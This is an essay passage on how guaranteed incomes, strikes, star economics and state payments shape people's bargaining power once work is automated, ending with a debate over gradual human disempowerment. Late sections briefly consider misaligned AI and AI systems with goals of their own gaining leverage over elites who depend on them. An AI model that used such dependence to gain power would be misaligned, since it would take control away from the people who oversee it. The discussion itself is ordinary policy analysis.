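The two pianists in the first rows may play equally well, and the hotel values them equally, but the one with a guaranteed income gets almost three times as much. She receives that income whether or not she plays, so it raises her fee only by making her less desperate. If she would still play for $10 and still couldn't wait, she would get $48 like the other pianist.

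Evidence that a guaranteed income strengthens people's bargaining position is mixed. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Germany in which 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years, while 1,580 others served as a comparison group. The money had no effect on employment, and recipients seemed no choosier about the wages they would accept. Their self-reported working time fell by about 1.3 hours a week. But employers didn't seem to capture any of the money by paying recipients less. The recipients weren't unemployed at the start and knew the payments would end, so people with no prospect of wages might respond more strongly.

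A whole town may be a better test, because employers then face a different workforce rather than a few unusual applicants. In the late 1970s, everyone in Dauphin, Manitoba, could claim a guaranteed income. In *The employer response to the guaranteed annual income*, Calnitsky (2020) used an old survey of local firms to examine whether such an income subsidises low wages or makes workers harder to hire by giving them an alternative. He found support for the second theory. According to BIEN, a basic income network, he concluded that business organisations are unlikely to support a basic income if it increases workers' bargaining power.

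The lower rows of the table show what happens when pianists outnumber hotels. If 20 pianists want to play at five hotels, anyone who asks for $50 will lose the job to someone who asks for $40, and the fee falls to what the pianists could get elsewhere. In this case, a guaranteed income raises the fee from $10 to $60, even if the pianists never speak to one another.

A guaranteed income could also lower pay for enjoyable work. People with secure incomes and no jobs would have plenty of time to practise the piano, and some would play for free to have an audience. A guaranteed income would probably do more to raise pay for nurses on night shifts than for pianists.

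### Acting together

The 20 pianists could agree not to play for less than $130. Hotels would still gain from hiring them, but there would be work for only five each night, so the other 15 would be tempted to offer $120. The agreement would probably last only if the pianists took turns or shared the money.

American film and television actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023 and won an agreement that studios would get their consent to use digital copies of them and pay them for it. The strikers included stars as well as actors whom the studios could easily have replaced.

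Imas's relational sector might not make such cooperation any easier. Clara Collier's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* looks at societies where people's position depended on whom they knew. One was the West End of Boston, a working-class Italian American neighbourhood that the sociologist Herbert Gans studied in 1957 and 1958. People there spent most evenings with the same relatives and childhood friends, but these friendships weren't enough to save their homes. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, they repeatedly failed to organise against it. They distrusted anyone who tried to lead, and they had few organisations, such as unions, to act through. Gans thought much of this distrust was a reasonable response to poverty, exploitative bosses and corrupt politicians, so their close friendships may not have been its main cause.

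Collier's other examples include the courtiers of Louis XIV and those of the Russian court described in Catherine the Great's memoirs. They were rich but had to compete constantly for favour. Louis had little to fear from any one courtier, because another would gladly take that courtier's place. He would have had more to fear if they had all gone home, but each had a reason to stay and report on the others.

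A commenter under Imas's essay warned that relational work could become feudal in this way. Whether it does may depend on how many customers each person has. A music teacher with 40 pupils loses 2.5% of her income if she offends one family, but a private musician with a single patron loses all of it. Collier recalls Adam Smith's view that commerce made better friendships possible, because people who could earn a living from strangers no longer had to choose friends for their usefulness. Imas's relational sector would keep this advantage if many people could afford human services, but not if only a few could.

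### A few stars and everyone else

Demand for human performers can be large even if most performers have no bargaining power. Suppose buyers spend $100 million a year on 10,000 performers, and each performer earns the top performer's pay divided by their own rank, so the tenth earns a tenth as much as the first. The top performer earns about $10 million, and the top 100 earn 53% of the total. The performer in the middle earns about $2,000. If the 5,000 lowest-paid performers all stopped work, buyers would lose performances that account for only 7% of their spending.

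Real performers' incomes are very unequal too. At the time of the 2023 strike, only about one in seven members of the actors' union earned the roughly $26,000 a year from acting needed to qualify for its health plan. More fields to excel in might not help much because, as Willemyns warns, each could have its own few stars.

The qualities that make someone a star may also be hard to acquire. The economist Tyler Cowen told an audience that charisma and looks will matter more, and that the "egghead class" will lose status (reported in Fortune (2026)). Connections might matter as well. Collier describes rich women in an American city in the 1980s who organised charity work among people they already knew. One woman still called herself an outsider 20 years after marrying into one of the city's oldest families, though her own family was just as distinguished. If hiring in the relational sector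 worked like this, newcomers would struggle to get jobs even if they were pleasant.

Imas's point that relational workers are mostly people such as nurses, not performers, is a good answer to the worry about stars, because one nurse can't look after 10,000 patients (he also makes this point in JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*). But most nurses are easier to replace than a famous singer, so they would have to organise to gain much from being wanted. A singer can bargain alone, but nobody else benefits unless she chooses to bargain for them.

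### How the four roles depend on one another

People can use their political voice to secure government payments, and they spend some of that money on the work of human makers. If voters lose their influence, those makers may be hit hardest.

Suppose ten million households each receive $20,000 a year. Each spends the first $8,000 on necessities that machines provide and a quarter of the rest, or $3,000, on human-made goods and services, so makers receive $30 billion in total. If the government then halves the payments, each household has only $2,000 left after necessities and spends $500 of it on human work. Makers' income from these households falls by five-sixths, to $5 billion, although people value their work as much as before.

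The makers then depend more on government payments and have more to lose by criticising whoever sets those payments. Firms that sell to households lose customers and may have less reason to lobby for households. An owner who wants admirers or dependants would find it easier to recruit them. This is why Imas worries about people living on a cheque from whichever politicians are in power. The economist Noreena Hertz makes a similar complaint about AI leaders who want to share the returns from AI but keep the chips and models. She writes that a small elite would own the technology and hand everyone else a cheque.

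*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, predicts that governments will lose their incentive to look after citizens once they get most of their revenue from AI. It recommends passing the tax before that happens. But it overstates its comparison with oil states by saying that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Even if the tax passed early, later governments would still have to enforce it and spend the money on the public.

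In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of giving people a more secure claim. A basic income gives people influence only through their votes. A state-owned fund also gives the government a shareholder's say in companies. If citizens hold the shares themselves, they can collect dividends even when a company moves abroad. The most extreme option would give each citizen a "kill switch" for some of the machines, so that people could switch them off as workers now withhold their labour.

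Giving citizens kill switches for the machines would only partly restore the leverage of a strike. If 50 million citizens each controlled an equal share of a country's machines, nobody would notice one person switching hers off. Five million people acting together could shut down a tenth of the machines, but a government with that much spare capacity could carry on. It could also threaten people or confiscate their switches. So people would still need protection from force and a way to act together.

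Trammell and Ho also describe why payments might last without any of this. Every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour isn't considered very valuable, such as the elderly and disabled. Each rich person pays tax partly because courts funded by the others' taxes would make him comply if he didn't. Such an arrangement could continue indefinitely after automation. But the rich could also renegotiate it among themselves, and the recipients would have little to bargain with.

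### Critics of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another until people have little control over any of them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson agrees that this could happen to most people but doubts it would happen to everyone. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, they might multiply until each earned only enough to pay for its computing power and had nothing left to save. Governments could also tax AI systems' earnings.

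Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies could lose power unless their AI was misaligned, meaning it pursued goals they hadn't intended. Aligned AI could warn them, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all people still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

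This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to people outside the elite. They would have about as much bargaining power under a few dozen humans as under AI systems.

In the comments, some of the paper's authors replied that shares and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people without wages would rely on the state more than they do now. When Davidson asked why, one of them answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right for wealthy households as well as people on benefits.

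Kulveit and his co-authors also doubt that people with formal power keep real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that kings began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads with only a small part of the wealth around them. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded.

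Both have a point, but in the English case the leverage came from the king's need for money. Charles I recalled Parliament in 1640 to fund a war, and Parliament demanded concessions. Full automation would take this kind of leverage away from the public. AI systems might gain it if the elite couldn't run anything without them, although only systems with goals of their own would have a reason to use it.

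One of the paper's authors objected that Davidson had treated the economy, culture and the state too separately, because losses in one could easily add to losses in the others, particularly if the idea that it is good to hand power to AI quickly became popular. Davidson answered that the paper hadn't explained why the three wouldn't improve one another instead, given that they start out fairly good. People with money could, for instance, pay for truthful AI advisers and support politicians who protected their property. Much probably depends on how many people have property or secure payments when wages disappear, because those with neither can't pay for advisers or campaigns.

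*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that such accounts neglect the possibility that AI progress could stall. A stall would help people most if it came while employers and governments still needed them, because people could then use their remaining leverage to secure shares, rights and controls on automated police.

Davidson suggests that much of the work on this problem can wait, because a gradual process would give people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. People would understand it better later, but their ability to respond might shrink over the same period. For example, by the time the government was visibly cutting people's payments, a general strike might do it no harm. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create new ways of sharing control over machines, but warn that the politically feasible options may at some point begin to narrow.
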